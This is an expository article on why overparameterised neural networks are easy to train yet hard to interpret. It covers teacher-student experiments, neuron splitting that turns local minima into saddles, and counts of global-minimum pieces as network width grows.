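# Why overparameterised neural networks are easy to train and hard to interpret

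## What the claim says and the terms it uses

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training procedure sets these numbers so that the function's outputs match a collection of examples. Most networks in everyday use have far more parameters than their task seems to require, and researchers call such networks overparameterised. A fairly crude training procedure can usually start from almost any random values and end at values that fit the examples. But even someone who can inspect every parameter of a trained network usually struggles to explain how it gets from input to output.

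Small networks can be harder to train than large ones, even when they have enough internal units (neurons) for the task. Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, trace this observation back to work from 1986 on XOR, the task of answering "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Two neurons are enough for XOR in theory, but training finds a solution more easily with more. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, tested this more cleanly. They generated data with a network of four neurons and trained other networks to reproduce it, from 50 random starts each. Networks with five neurons, one more than the task needs, fit the data perfectly from only a fraction of the starts, while networks with 45 neurons did so consistently.

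One common account explains the easy training and the difficult reading together. It has two parts:

- (a) Extra parameters multiply the good solutions, so training finds one easily.
- (b) The solutions that training finds in a larger network are more complex, so people have a harder time interpreting them.

An early form of part (a) appears in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014), which describes the best possible solutions as "in a sense ubiquitous", but only for extremely large networks that would overfit in any reasonable scenario. The nearest support for part (b) comes from *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025), which points out that heavily overparameterised networks are non-identifiable, meaning that many different parameter settings produce the same input-output behaviour. This doesn't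 establish part (b), which is about what each solution is like, because a task could have many solutions that are all simple.

So (b) does not follow from (a), and theorists tend to treat the two topics separately. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, covers the success of gradient-based training under one organising question and interpretability under another.

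### The network, the loss and the landscape

A network with two layers of weights is enough to state nearly everything that matters here:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

The input x is a list of numbers. The hidden layer has m neurons, and m is called its width. Each neuron multiplies the input numbers by its own incoming weights wᵢ, adds the products, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function, to the sum. A common choice of σ is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight aᵢ and adds these products to get its output. Many networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's sum before applying σ, and another to the output. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, written together as θ.

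The loss measures how badly the network fits N training examples (xₖ, yₖ). A standard version averages the squared errors:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₖ (f(xₖ) − yₖ)²

The loss L(θ) equals zero exactly when the network reproduces every example. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts at random parameters and repeatedly takes a small step, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). Here η sets the size of the step, and ∇L(θ) is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step moves the parameters in the opposite direction.

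"Downhill" refers to the loss landscape, a surface over all possible settings of θ whose height is the loss. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest possible loss, which is usually zero in the cases below. A local minimum is a setting that no small change improves, and from here on the term excludes global minima. Minima and saddle points both have zero gradient, but some directions lead down from a saddle point, as on a mountain pass. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which training ends there. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so a run that starts in the basin of a local minimum gets stuck even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Saddle points can delay a run badly, but they do less harm because a way down exists.

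On real data, it can be hard to tell whether a training run is stuck or just slow, or whether a perfect solution exists. Researchers therefore like to use a teacher-student set-up, in which they fix one network, the teacher, use it to label a set of inputs, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce those labels. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, a solution with zero loss exists, such as the teacher's own weights.

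Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, used this set-up to measure how often a student of just-sufficient width succeeds. Their teacher takes two input numbers and has four ReLU neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − b) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − b) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + b) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − b), with b = √3/2

Each ReLU neuron can bend the output surface along one straight line. The target surface bends along four different lines, so a student needs a width of at least four to match it. The team trained 100 students of width four on 30,000 labelled inputs, and 7 of them reached a global minimum. The team followed the descent with a high-precision solver and checked that the loss had stopped falling over at least 100,000 further iterations, so the other 93 did not fail because training ended too early.

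Part (a) means, in landscape terms, that widening a network enlarges the share of starting points that lie in basins of global minima. Counting minima is not enough to establish this, because a landscape could have many global minima with tiny basins. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) say it remains unclear how the count translates into a probability of reaching a global minimum.

### Two senses of "overparameterised"

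The word has two meanings in the literature, and evidence about one of them often gets quoted in support of the other.

A network is overparameterised *for the data* when it has more parameters than it needs to fit its training examples exactly. Authors often substitute a simpler test. The survey *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2020), for example, calls a network overparameterised when it has more parameters than data instances. Image-recognition networks easily meet this test. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) notes that the best networks of the time for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs, had at least 1.5 million parameters, or 25 per image. The interpolation threshold is the model size at which an exact fit first becomes possible, and the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) places deep networks beyond it for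 most tasks.

Livni and colleagues show why a network with enough neurons can fit any set of labels. If a network has N hidden neurons with random incoming weights, their responses to N examples will normally be linearly independent. Choosing the outgoing weights then amounts to solving N linear equations in N unknowns, which have a solution for any labels, including random ones.

A network is overparameterised *for the target* when it is wider than necessary to represent the function behind the data exactly. The smallest width at which a network can do this is called the minimal width, r*, so a network of width m is overparameterised when m > r*. Şimşek and colleagues use this definition. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) also use it in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, but note that it is "related but distinct" from comparing the number of parameters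 with the amount of data.

A student network can be overparameterised for the target but not for the data. Suppose a student of width seven learns from the four-neuron teacher. Each student neuron has two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, so with the output bias the student has 29 parameters. It has three more neurons than the target needs, but 29 parameters are very few for 30,000 examples. The student can still reach zero loss, but only because the labels come from a function that four neurons can compute. With a little random noise added to each label, the student can no longer fit the examples exactly, even though the target underneath still needs only four neurons. Sareen and colleagues make the general point that fitting noisy labels typically takes far more width than representing a simple function underneath them. The reverse can also happen. If a teacher that needs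 100 neurons labels just five inputs, the same width-seven student can fit all five exactly while being much too narrow for the target.

Martinelli and colleagues therefore treat the two thresholds as independent. A network may reach either one first as its width grows, and for some datasets no finite width represents the target. Nobody knows r* for a collection of photographs, so claims about practical image networks generally rely on the data sense. Exact results about teacher and student networks mostly use the target sense.

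### What interpreting a network involves

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the methods researchers use to explain trained networks. Three kinds of work matter for part (b).

Input attribution methods estimate which parts of an input drove an output. For an image classifier, a researcher can compute how sensitive the output is to each pixel and draw the result as a heat map. These methods scale well to large networks but do not show the steps between input and output. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

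Other researchers study individual neurons. They look for inputs that make a neuron respond strongly, guess what it detects, and then change its activity to see whether the output shifts as expected. This works well when a neuron responds to a single concept, such as the word "blue". But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often search instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, frequently as patterns across many neurons. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions.

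In the most ambitious kind of work, researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's units and connections that the researchers think carries out a given behaviour. They test it by removing or freezing everything else, and if the behaviour remains, the circuit is called faithful. The search takes a lot of work in large networks, where the computation may be spread over many components. Even a circuit that passes the test may be only one of several mechanisms that jointly produce the behaviour.

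Extra width need not affect every kind of interpretation equally. If a narrow network and a wide one compute exactly the same function, their outputs have the same sensitivity to every input, so a heat map of those sensitivities is identical for both. Any difference in how hard the two are to interpret must therefore arise when someone studies their neurons or circuits.

### Three things "complex" can mean

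Part (b) is the claim that larger networks reach more complex solutions. Suppose we build a five-neuron student from the four-neuron teacher by copying the teacher's first neuron and dividing its outgoing weight between the two copies, for example 0.9 of it to one and 0.1 to the other. The student has an extra neuron but gives the same output as the teacher for every input, so whether it is a more complex solution depends on what "complex" means.

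If "complex" describes the *input-output function*, the answer is no, because the function has not changed. A larger network can represent more complicated functions, but that is weak evidence about which function training will select. *Theory IIIb* (2018), a paper on generalisation in deep networks, rejects the number of parameters as a measure of a function's complexity and prefers measures such as the size of the weights (their norm) or the number of bits needed to specify the function. There is even some reason to expect the reverse of part (b). The statistician Andrea Montanari told Communications of the ACM that the perfect fits which training reaches in very large models have "a special simplicity". Researchers use this idea to explain double descent, in which prediction error peaks near the interpolation threshold and then falls again as models grow.

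If "complex" describes the *weights*, the student is more complex than the teacher, at least on a plain count. It has one more neuron's worth of numbers, and a thousand surplus neurons would add far more. Many of these numbers can be redundant, though. Someone who notices the copied neuron can merge it with the original and recover the teacher. Practical networks also seem to have a good deal of redundancy. *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks* (2020) cites evidence that pruned networks, from which researchers have deleted many weights, can perform about as well as the originals.

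Finally, "complex" may describe the explanation a person would have to give. The explanation may be long, or there may be several rival explanations and no reason to prefer one. In the five-neuron student, the two copies have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, but any other division of the weight would work as well. The split is an accident of training, so an analyst would be wrong to assign the copies different roles because of it.

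Braun and colleagues show how far this freedom can go in two-layer networks without an activation function, where the output for an input x is W₂W₁x and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the activity of the hidden neurons but not the output. In one demonstration, the network places items in a hierarchy. The team chose weights for which the hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant, and the network solved the task as well as before.

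The elephant example is not enough to prove part (b), because in these linear networks the freedom to choose Q exists even at the smallest hidden layer that can do the task, so surplus width is not its only source. This freedom also shrinks a great deal under the mild condition that the solution has the smallest total weights. Braun and colleagues prove that the training data then fully determine which inputs have similar hidden activity. How ambiguous a network is therefore depends on which solution training reached, as well as on how many solutions exist.

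Part (b) can therefore be true of the weights, false of the function and still disputed for the explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand of how they do it may widen as models scale. But a bigger model usually does more things than a smaller one, and more behaviour takes more explaining whether or not any parameter is surplus. A fair test of part (b) has to hold the behaviour fixed and change only the size, which comparisons between real systems usually don't do.

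## How added neurons turn local minima into saddle points

Training a narrow network is hard in the worst case. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) cites a 1988 proof by Blum and Rivest that training one specific small network is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. But the proof concerns worst-case datasets, and it doesn't establish whether training on ordinary data is hard.

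Gradient descent can also get stuck when the data are very clean, as Safran and Shamir (2017) showed in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. Their teacher network sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons whose incoming weight vectors are orthogonal and have length one. The inputs are Gaussian, and the loss is averaged over their whole distribution, so a shortage of examples can't explain a failed run. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of teacher and student widths up to 20. When both networks had fewer than six neurons, every run seemed to reach a global minimum. With six or more, students exactly as wide as their teacher often got stuck, and this happened more often as the networks grew.

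Safran and Shamir used guaranteed-precision arithmetic at the end points to check that these runs were stuck and not just slow. The gradient there was tiny, the loss curved upwards in every direction, and the higher-order terms were too small to undo that curvature. A true local minimum therefore had to lie within about two millionths of each point they checked. This gave a computer-assisted proof that bad minima exist for every k from 6 to 20.

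Students with one neuron more than the teacher got stuck much less often, although Safran and Shamir proved that some bad minima remain, for example with 8 teacher neurons and 9 student neurons. With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck. These students were only slightly overparameterised, and only relative to the target.

### Splitting a neuron

To see why one or two neurons can make such a difference, start with a narrow network at a local minimum and write eₖ = f(xₖ) − yₖ for its error on example k. Now add a neuron with any incoming weights v and an outgoing weight of zero. The output stays the same, and so does the loss. But the slope of the loss with respect to the new outgoing weight is

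(2/N) Σₖ eₖσ(v·xₖ)

and for most choices of v this sum isn't zero. Gradient descent can then lower the loss straight away. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, make this observation inside a proof. Their main subject was the exceptions, where the wider network computes the old function and its gradient is still zero.

The important exceptions are copies. Take a neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and replace it with two neurons that both have incoming weights w. Give one the outgoing weight γa and the other (1−γ)a. The five-neuron student from the previous section, with its shares of 0.9 and 0.1, is the case γ = 0.9. This operation is known as neuron splitting, and it leaves the function unchanged:

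γaσ(w·x) + (1−γ)aσ(w·x) = aσ(w·x)

It leaves the gradient at zero as well. Because the narrow network was at a minimum, the slopes for the original neuron were already zero:

Σₖ eₖσ(w·xₖ) = 0 and a Σₖ eₖσ′(w·xₖ)xₖ = 0

Here σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Splitting doesn't alter the errors eₖ, so the slope for each copy's outgoing weight is still proportional to the first sum. The slope for each copy's incoming weights is proportional to the second sum, multiplied by γ for one copy and by 1−γ for the other. All of these slopes are zero, and the slopes for the remaining neurons are unchanged.

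The argument works for every real γ, including negative values and values above one. A single minimum of the narrow network therefore becomes a line of points in the wider one, all with zero gradient and the same loss.

### Pulling the copies apart

Each point on this line is either a local minimum or a saddle, because local maxima don't occur in these networks, except where the loss is locally constant. To find out which it is, move the copies' incoming weights in opposite directions, to w + (1−γ)d and w − γd, where d is a small vector. The weighted average of the two stays at w, so their first-order effects on the output cancel. What remains is a second-order change:

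Δf(x) ≈ ½γ(1−γ) a σ″(w·x)(d·x)²

The corresponding change in the loss is

ΔL ≈ γ(1−γ) dᵀMd, where M = (a/N) Σₖ eₖσ″(w·xₖ)xₖxₖᵀ

M is a symmetric matrix with one row and one column for each incoming weight, counting a bias as a weight on an extra input that always equals one. *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) calls this matrix the inner Hessian, up to a constant factor.

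The narrow network's curvature already includes M. If the single neuron moves by d, the loss has curvature 2dᵀMd plus a non-negative term from the first-order change in the output. At a local minimum, this second term can offset negative curvature from M. If two copies of the neuron move in opposite directions, their first-order changes cancel, so the second term disappears and the negative curvature remains.

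The signs of M and γ(1−γ) decide what each point on the line is:

| Sign of dᵀMd | Both shares positive (0 < γ < 1) | One share negative (γ < 0 or γ > 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on d | saddle | saddle |
| Always positive | local minimum | saddle |
| Always negative | saddle | local minimum |

The two boundary points, γ = 0 and γ = 1, are saddles in all three cases. Fukumizu and Amari proved these results for networks with one hidden layer, one output and a smooth activation function such as tanh. They also assumed that the loss curves upwards in every direction at the narrow network's minimum. If the narrow network already fits every example, all the errors are zero, so M is zero and splitting a neuron cannot lower the loss any further.

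People now often cite this theorem for the slogan that minima become saddles, but Fukumizu and Amari valued it partly because it gave them a rigorous proof that local minima exist in such networks. In one simulation, they fitted a single logistic neuron without a bias to data from a two-neuron function with a little noise. The neuron had one incoming weight, so M was a single number whose sign couldn't depend on direction, and it was positive. When they split the neuron into equal halves, the wider network also had a local minimum there, and the loss was higher at all of the million random points they tested nearby.

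Ding and colleagues extended the classification to any number of copies. If M is positive in every direction, the split point is a local minimum exactly when all the shares are positive. If M is negative in every direction, it is a local minimum exactly when one share is positive and all the others are negative. Three copies with shares of 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6 meet neither condition, so that split gives a saddle whenever M is not zero. Splitting a saddle always gives more saddles, as Şimşek and colleagues had also proved, so copying a neuron never removes an existing way to lower the loss.

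ReLU needs separate treatment because it has no curvature except at its kink. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, returned to the Gaussian set-up, where averaging over all inputs makes the loss smooth. They proved that splitting one neuron turns a non-global minimum into a saddle if the sizes of the neurons' weights meet a certain condition, which they checked in experiments. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves that adding one or two neurons turns several infinite families of symmetric non-global minima into saddles.

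Safran and colleagues proved that when student and teacher have equal width, the loss curves upwards in every direction around each global minimum. They also showed that if the student has any extra neurons, there are points with negative curvature arbitrarily close to the global minima (at least those where the loss is smooth). A few extra neurons therefore don't help in this set-up by making the landscape more bowl-shaped around the solutions. The disappearance of bad minima is a good candidate for the source of their benefit.

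Splitting can also serve as a training method. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020) describes a procedure that trains a network normally until it stops at a local minimum, then splits a neuron into two equal copies and pushes them apart along the direction in which M is most negative. If M has no negative direction, splitting into equal copies doesn't help, and the network is called "splitting stable". According to the table above, a split with one negative share could still create a direction that lowers the loss if M is positive.

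### Networks with several hidden layers

In a deeper network, a neuron usually has outgoing weights to many neurons in the next layer, and a split divides all of them in the same proportion. The gradient stays at zero here too. Petzka and Sminchisescu worked out when splitting a neuron at an isolated local minimum of the smaller network produces a local minimum of the larger one. Their result covers fully connected networks with one output and a sigmoid-like activation function.

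They found two conditions. The first is the old one: a matrix much like M must have the same sign in every direction, and γ must lie in the matching range. The second applies separately to each neuron s that receives input from the split neuron:

Dₛ = Σₖ gₖₛσ′(nₖ)hₖ = 0

Here gₖₛ is the rate at which the loss on example k changes with the input to neuron s, nₖ is the split neuron's input before activation, and hₖ is the vector of activations in the layer below. The zero gradient of the smaller network only guarantees that a weighted sum of the Dₛ is zero. If the network has a single output, there is only one Dₛ for the last hidden layer, so it must be zero. In earlier layers, the guarantee is usually not enough to make every Dₛ zero.

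If Dₛ is non-zero, the loss can be reduced even where M alone would prevent it. Shifting a small amount δ of outgoing weight to neuron s from one copy to the other doesn't change the loss by itself. Moving the copies apart by d as well adds a term of about δ(d·Dₛ), which is negative for a suitable direction of d. When d is much smaller than δ, this term outweighs the contribution of M. Consistent with this, Petzka and Sminchisescu report that splits in deeper layers seem to give local minima only rarely. Fukumizu and Amari had already noticed that having several outputs makes the points on the line saddles.

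### A student that escapes

Martinelli and colleagues (2026) made an example small enough to draw. The teacher has two inputs and four neurons with the softplus activation log(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of ReLU. A student with three neurons converged to a local minimum with a loss of about 10⁻⁴. They then returned to the same starting weights, split the student's third neuron into two almost equal parts (γ = ½ + 10⁻¹⁵), and trained the resulting four-neuron student.

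At first the two runs looked much alike, but the two halves moved more slowly because the gradient for each half's incoming weights is about half as large as before. The wider student's loss levelled off near the value where the narrow student had stopped. Then the two halves, which had moved together until then, separated. The loss fell again, and all four neurons converged to the teacher's weights.

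The tiny difference between the halves matters because, as Şimşek and colleagues proved, two neurons with identical weights stay identical under exact gradient descent. The team got similar results with exactly equal halves, but suspects that rounding errors separated them. Near a saddle, a small displacement ε along a direction of negative curvature grows roughly like εe^(λt), where λ is the strength of that curvature. It becomes visible after a time of about (1/λ)log(1/ε), and the logarithm is only about 35 for ε = 10⁻¹⁵. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) finds the same log(1/ε) dependence for two ReLU neurons that leave a saddle by moving apart.

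Martinelli and colleagues (2026) call a direction of negative curvature at such an inherited point an "escape dimension". Each redundant neuron adds at most one escape dimension per parameter. They argue that escape dimensions explain the success of wide networks better than the popular idea that a wide network contains a lucky small one. They state their theorem informally as saying that every local minimum of a small network becomes a saddle in a larger one, but they define "saddle" loosely enough to include lines with stretches of local minima.

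The example illustrates the mechanism well, but it is weak evidence for part (a), the claim that surplus parameters make good solutions easier to find. The three-neuron student was too narrow to reach zero loss, and the wider one only matched the teacher's width, so neither had surplus parameters. The team also tested a more relevant case, in which a four-neuron student got stuck at a local minimum and splitting one neuron gave it a fifth. The student escaped and reached a lower loss but then stopped at another local minimum, so escaping one does not guarantee reaching a global minimum.

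Ordinary training also starts from random neurons, with no copies among them. The theory still matters there because a bad minimum that has become a saddle no longer has a basin that can trap training runs. Where those runs end up depends on the rest of the loss landscape, including how many global minima it has.

### Where escape is slow or fails

Some stretches of the line remain local minima, as the table shows. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, call such a stretch a plateau saddle, because the line continues into true saddles at the ends of the stretch. The function x²(1 − y²) has the same shape. Its line x = 0 is the floor of a valley for y between −1 and 1, and a ridge beyond those values.

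The 2025 team trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a target with two inputs to see how often training ends on a plateau saddle. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of runs ended on one, where at least two neurons had the same incoming weights. With biases, plateau saddles almost disappeared. A likely reason is that a bias adds a row and a column to M, which makes it harder for M to have the same sign in every direction.

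The same experiments also revealed "channels to infinity" next to the saddle lines. Along these channels, the incoming weights of two neurons become more and more similar while their outgoing weights diverge to plus and minus infinity. The loss keeps falling, but so slowly that training appears to have reached an ordinary flat minimum. Networks with biases ended up in such channels with substantial probability on every dataset tested, and more often when the target function was rough. The losses there were similar to those at ordinary local minima, so turning the original minimum into saddles doesn't guarantee a good solution nearby.

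Even when a way out exists, training can take a long time to find it. In another of Fukumizu and Amari's simulations, a network of three tanh neurons started close to a split local minimum and learned from one example at a time. The error barely moved for about 50,000 passes through the data, then dropped suddenly. They suggest that the noise from single examples pushes the weights back and forth along the flat stretch until they happen to reach the part made of saddles. Amari, Park and Ozeki (2006) describe plateaus and slow learning as a general effect of such degenerate regions, where different weights give the same function.

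A larger gap in the theory is that theorems about splitting cover only the minima a wide network inherits from a narrow one, and the wide network can also have minima of its own. Safran and Shamir proved that bad minima exist with one surplus neuron, so widening a network by one neuron doesn't always remove them all.

Extreme width does not remove every bad minimum either. Petzka and Sminchisescu built a counterexample from a one-neuron network at a local minimum with positive M. They split the neuron repeatedly, always with positive shares. Each split multiplies M by a positive number, so the point stays a local minimum at any width, even with more neurons than training examples. All the hidden neurons in this network have identical incoming weights, and training from a sensible random start has a vanishingly small chance of ending there.

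These minima are also "non-attracting", meaning that from points arbitrarily close by, some path leads to a lower loss without going uphill. The path can follow the line at constant loss until one share turns negative, and then go down. Petzka and Sminchisescu proved that all bad minima are non-attracting in networks with a layer wider than the number of training examples, provided that later layers never get wider. But plain gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, even if a path further along leads down. Any proof that it always succeeds in such networks therefore has to use something besides the shape of the loss landscape, such as the random start, the noise in the training steps or the properties of the data.

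## How the set of global minima grows with width

Part (a) is the claim that extra parameters increase the number of good solutions. Şimşek and colleagues tested it by counting solutions for two-layer student networks that learn from a teacher network. They assumed that a network of minimal width r* has only one zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons.

Swapping two different hidden neurons, along with all their weights, gives a different point in parameter space but doesn't change the network's output. The r* different neurons in a network can be ordered in r*! ways, so a student exactly as wide as a four-neuron teacher has 4! = 24 global minima. Each one is isolated, meaning that every small change to its weights raises the loss.

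ReLU networks don't quite fit this description. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so even a minimal ReLU network has continuous families of solutions. The count below applies to activation functions without this scaling symmetry.

### One spare neuron joins the solutions

With a fifth neuron, the 24 isolated minima become parts of a single connected set. Suppose positions 1 and 2 in the student hold teacher neurons A and B, and position 5 holds a spare neuron with an outgoing weight of zero. These steps swap A and B while the loss stays at zero:

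1. Change the spare neuron's incoming weights until they equal A's. The output stays the same because the outgoing weight is zero.
2. Shift A's outgoing weight gradually from position 1 to position 5. The two neurons respond identically, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. Position 1 now holds the spare neuron.
3. Move B from position 2 to position 1 in the same way, and then move A from position 5 to position 2.

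Every reordering is a series of swaps, so a zero-loss path connects any two of the old minima. Şimşek and colleagues proved that the same holds in deeper networks if each hidden layer has at least one spare neuron. If a layer with r neurons has no spare neuron, its r! orderings stay disconnected.

### Counting the flat pieces

The connected set consists of flat pieces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents). T(r*, m) is the number of these pieces for a student of width m. On each piece, the surplus neurons either copy a teacher neuron and split its outgoing weight between the copies, or contribute nothing to the output. Those that contribute nothing include neurons with zero outgoing weight, and groups of neurons with equal incoming weights whose outgoing weights together cancel.

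For the four-neuron teacher and a student of width five, the set of global minima has T = 360 pieces. In 240 of them, two student neurons share the role of one teacher neuron. In the other 120, one student neuron is unused. If the network has two inputs, one output and no biases, a piece with a shared role is a line, because the only freedom is in how the two neurons divide the teacher neuron's outgoing weight. A piece with an unused neuron is a plane, because that neuron's two incoming weights are free. Each plane meets four of the lines, at the points where the unused neuron's incoming weights equal those of a teacher neuron.

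Şimşek and colleagues compared 360 with the number of pieces that a wide network inherits from narrower ones, to see whether it is large. Splitting neurons into copies turns each critical point of a narrow network (a point with zero gradient) into a set of critical points in a wider one. G(r, m) is the number of flat pieces in that set when the narrow network has width r and the wider one has width m. It counts only pieces made by copying neurons, because adding an unused neuron at a non-zero loss usually makes the gradient non-zero.

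G(r, m) is therefore the number of ways to assign m positions to r neurons so that each neuron gets at least one:

G(r, m) = Σᵢ₌₁ʳ (−1)ʳ⁻ⁱ C(r, i) iᵐ

C(r, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from r. There are rᵐ assignments in total, and the alternating terms remove those that leave out a neuron. For r = 3, the formula gives 3ᵐ − 3·2ᵐ + 3.

For global minima, the count also has to include neurons that contribute nothing. If there are u of them, they can occupy C(m, u) different sets of positions, and the remaining m − u positions go to the teacher's neurons:

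T(r, m) = G(r, m) + Σᵤ₌₁ᵐ⁻ʳ C(m, u) G(r, m − u) g(u), where g(u) = Σⱼ₌₁ᵘ G(j, u)/j!

The factor g(u) is the number of ways to divide the u neurons into groups with equal incoming weights. It equals 1 for one neuron and 2 for two, which can form one pair or stay separate. At width six, T(4, 6) = 1,560 + 6·240·1 + 15·24·2 = 3,720.

| Student width m | Global-minimum pieces, T(4, m) | Pieces inherited from one critical point of width 3, G(3, m) | Inherited pieces per global-minimum piece |
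|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 36 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 360 | 150 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 3,720 | 540 | 0.15 |

Both numbers rise quickly, but the global minima increase faster. The inherited pieces are mostly saddles, though some may contain stretches of local minima.

### When the global minima take over

Larger teachers need more surplus neurons before the balance shifts. Consider a student with h neurons more than the minimal width, and the saddles it inherits from one critical point of width r* − 1. Şimşek and colleagues proved that for fixed h and large r*, the number of saddle pieces per global-minimum piece is about

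r* / (2(h + 1))

When the teacher has 100 neurons and the student has one more, there are about 25 saddle pieces for every piece of the global minimum. For saddles that come from networks of width r* − k, the ratio grows like the kth power of r*, so saddles from much narrower networks are even more numerous.

When a network is much wider than the minimal width r*, its loss landscape has far more global-minimum pieces than saddle pieces. At width m, there are at most about ((r* − 1)/r*)ᵐ saddle pieces per global-minimum piece. For a four-neuron teacher and a student of width 45, this bound is roughly two in a million.

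That bound depends on how many distinct critical points the narrower networks have, not counting reorderings of their neurons. Şimşek and colleagues assumed at most C(r* − 1, k − 1) such points at width r* − k. For r* = 4, this allows only one at width three, three at width two and three at width one, and a real network could easily have more.

The limit doesn't need such a strict assumption. G(3, m) grows like 3ᵐ and T(4, m) grows at least as fast as 4ᵐ, so the global minima eventually outnumber any fixed number of inherited families, though the width at which this happens depends on how many families there are. If the three-neuron network had ten distinct critical points, they would produce 1,500 pieces at width five, against 360 for the global minimum. At width six they would still lead, by 5,400 to 3,720, and the global minima would overtake them only at width seven, with 33,600 pieces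 against 18,060.

Martinelli and colleagues (2026) place the crossover near m = 1.5r*, counting one critical point at each narrower width. They report that by four times the teacher's width, global minima vastly outnumber the inherited saddles.

Depth strengthens the imbalance between saddle pieces and global-minimum pieces, whichever is more numerous. If all hidden layers have the same minimal width and the same surplus, the ratio of saddle pieces to global-minimum pieces is the one-layer ratio raised to the power of the number of hidden layers. With three hidden layers, a one-layer ratio of two becomes eight, and a ratio of one half becomes one eighth.

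### Why a count of pieces is not a probability

Şimşek and colleagues ran the experiment mentioned at the beginning to illustrate this change of regime. Students of width 45 succeeded far more reliably than students of width five. The teacher had four sigmoid neurons, and the data were its outputs at 1,681 points on a grid. They trained the students with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and then used a second optimiser to move each one as close as possible to the nearest minimum. The contrast was similar when the teacher had three hidden layers of four neurons each.

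Some training runs fail at width five even though, according to the table, the global minima there already outnumber the saddles that come from width three by more than two to one. Training therefore does not become reliable at the crossover, at least if the narrower network has only one critical point. The formula for T also leaves out the additional symmetries of sigmoid networks.

More generally, having more global minima doesn't make training easier if the extra ones come only from reordering neurons. Random starting weights favour no particular ordering, so the 24 global minima of a width-four student have equally large basins. But a bad local minimum with four different neurons also has 24 copies, so the factor of 24 doesn't affect the chance of success.

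Another weakness of the comparison with saddles is that true saddles have no basins that trap training runs. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) also point out that the count omits critical points unrelated to symmetry, and that nobody knows what fraction of the inherited saddles hinder gradient descent.

Success rates from random starts are better evidence than any count of pieces, because they directly estimate the share of starts that lie in good basins. In another test, Şimşek and colleagues trained 50 students of width ten on a four-neuron teacher, using an activation function chosen to avoid extra symmetries, and all 50 reached a global minimum.

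Martinelli and colleagues (2026) tested a harder target, a teacher network with 30 hidden neurons that had learned to classify MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained 50 student networks at each of several widths to copy it. Slightly overparameterised students formed two clusters, a small one with low loss and a larger one with higher loss. As width increased, more students ended up in the low-loss cluster, and the loss of the others gradually fell.

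There is some evidence that saddles also matter less in wide networks. Şimşek and colleagues trained softplus networks of several widths on 10,000 MNIST images and tracked the size of the gradient. In narrow networks, the gradient shrank and then grew again, as it does when training approaches a saddle and escapes. These episodes were shorter in wider networks. The widest networks showed only small, rapid fluctuations, which the team interprets as brief passages from one saddle to the next.

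These results support the part of (a) about ease of training, since more width puts more random starts in good basins. They are much weaker evidence that the number of solutions is the cause.

### The solution set for finite data

The count depends on a teacher, and ordinary datasets don't come with one. For a network that is overparameterised for the data, the usual measure is the dimension of the solution set. Let p be the number of parameters and N the number of examples. A perfect fit has to satisfy N equations in p unknowns:

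f(xₖ; θ) = yₖ for k = 1, …, N

Each equation normally removes one degree of freedom. In three-dimensional space, for example, one equation leaves a surface and two leave a curve. The solutions should therefore form a set of dimension p − N. Cooper (2018) proved this for networks with smooth activation functions in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, though the labels may first need an arbitrarily small change.

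The proof treats the N outputs as one smooth map from parameters to lists of N numbers. If the gradients of the N outputs are linearly dependent at some solution, the equations don't remove N separate degrees of freedom. Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps, shows that this happens only for a set of label lists with measure zero, so a tiny shift of the labels is enough to avoid it.

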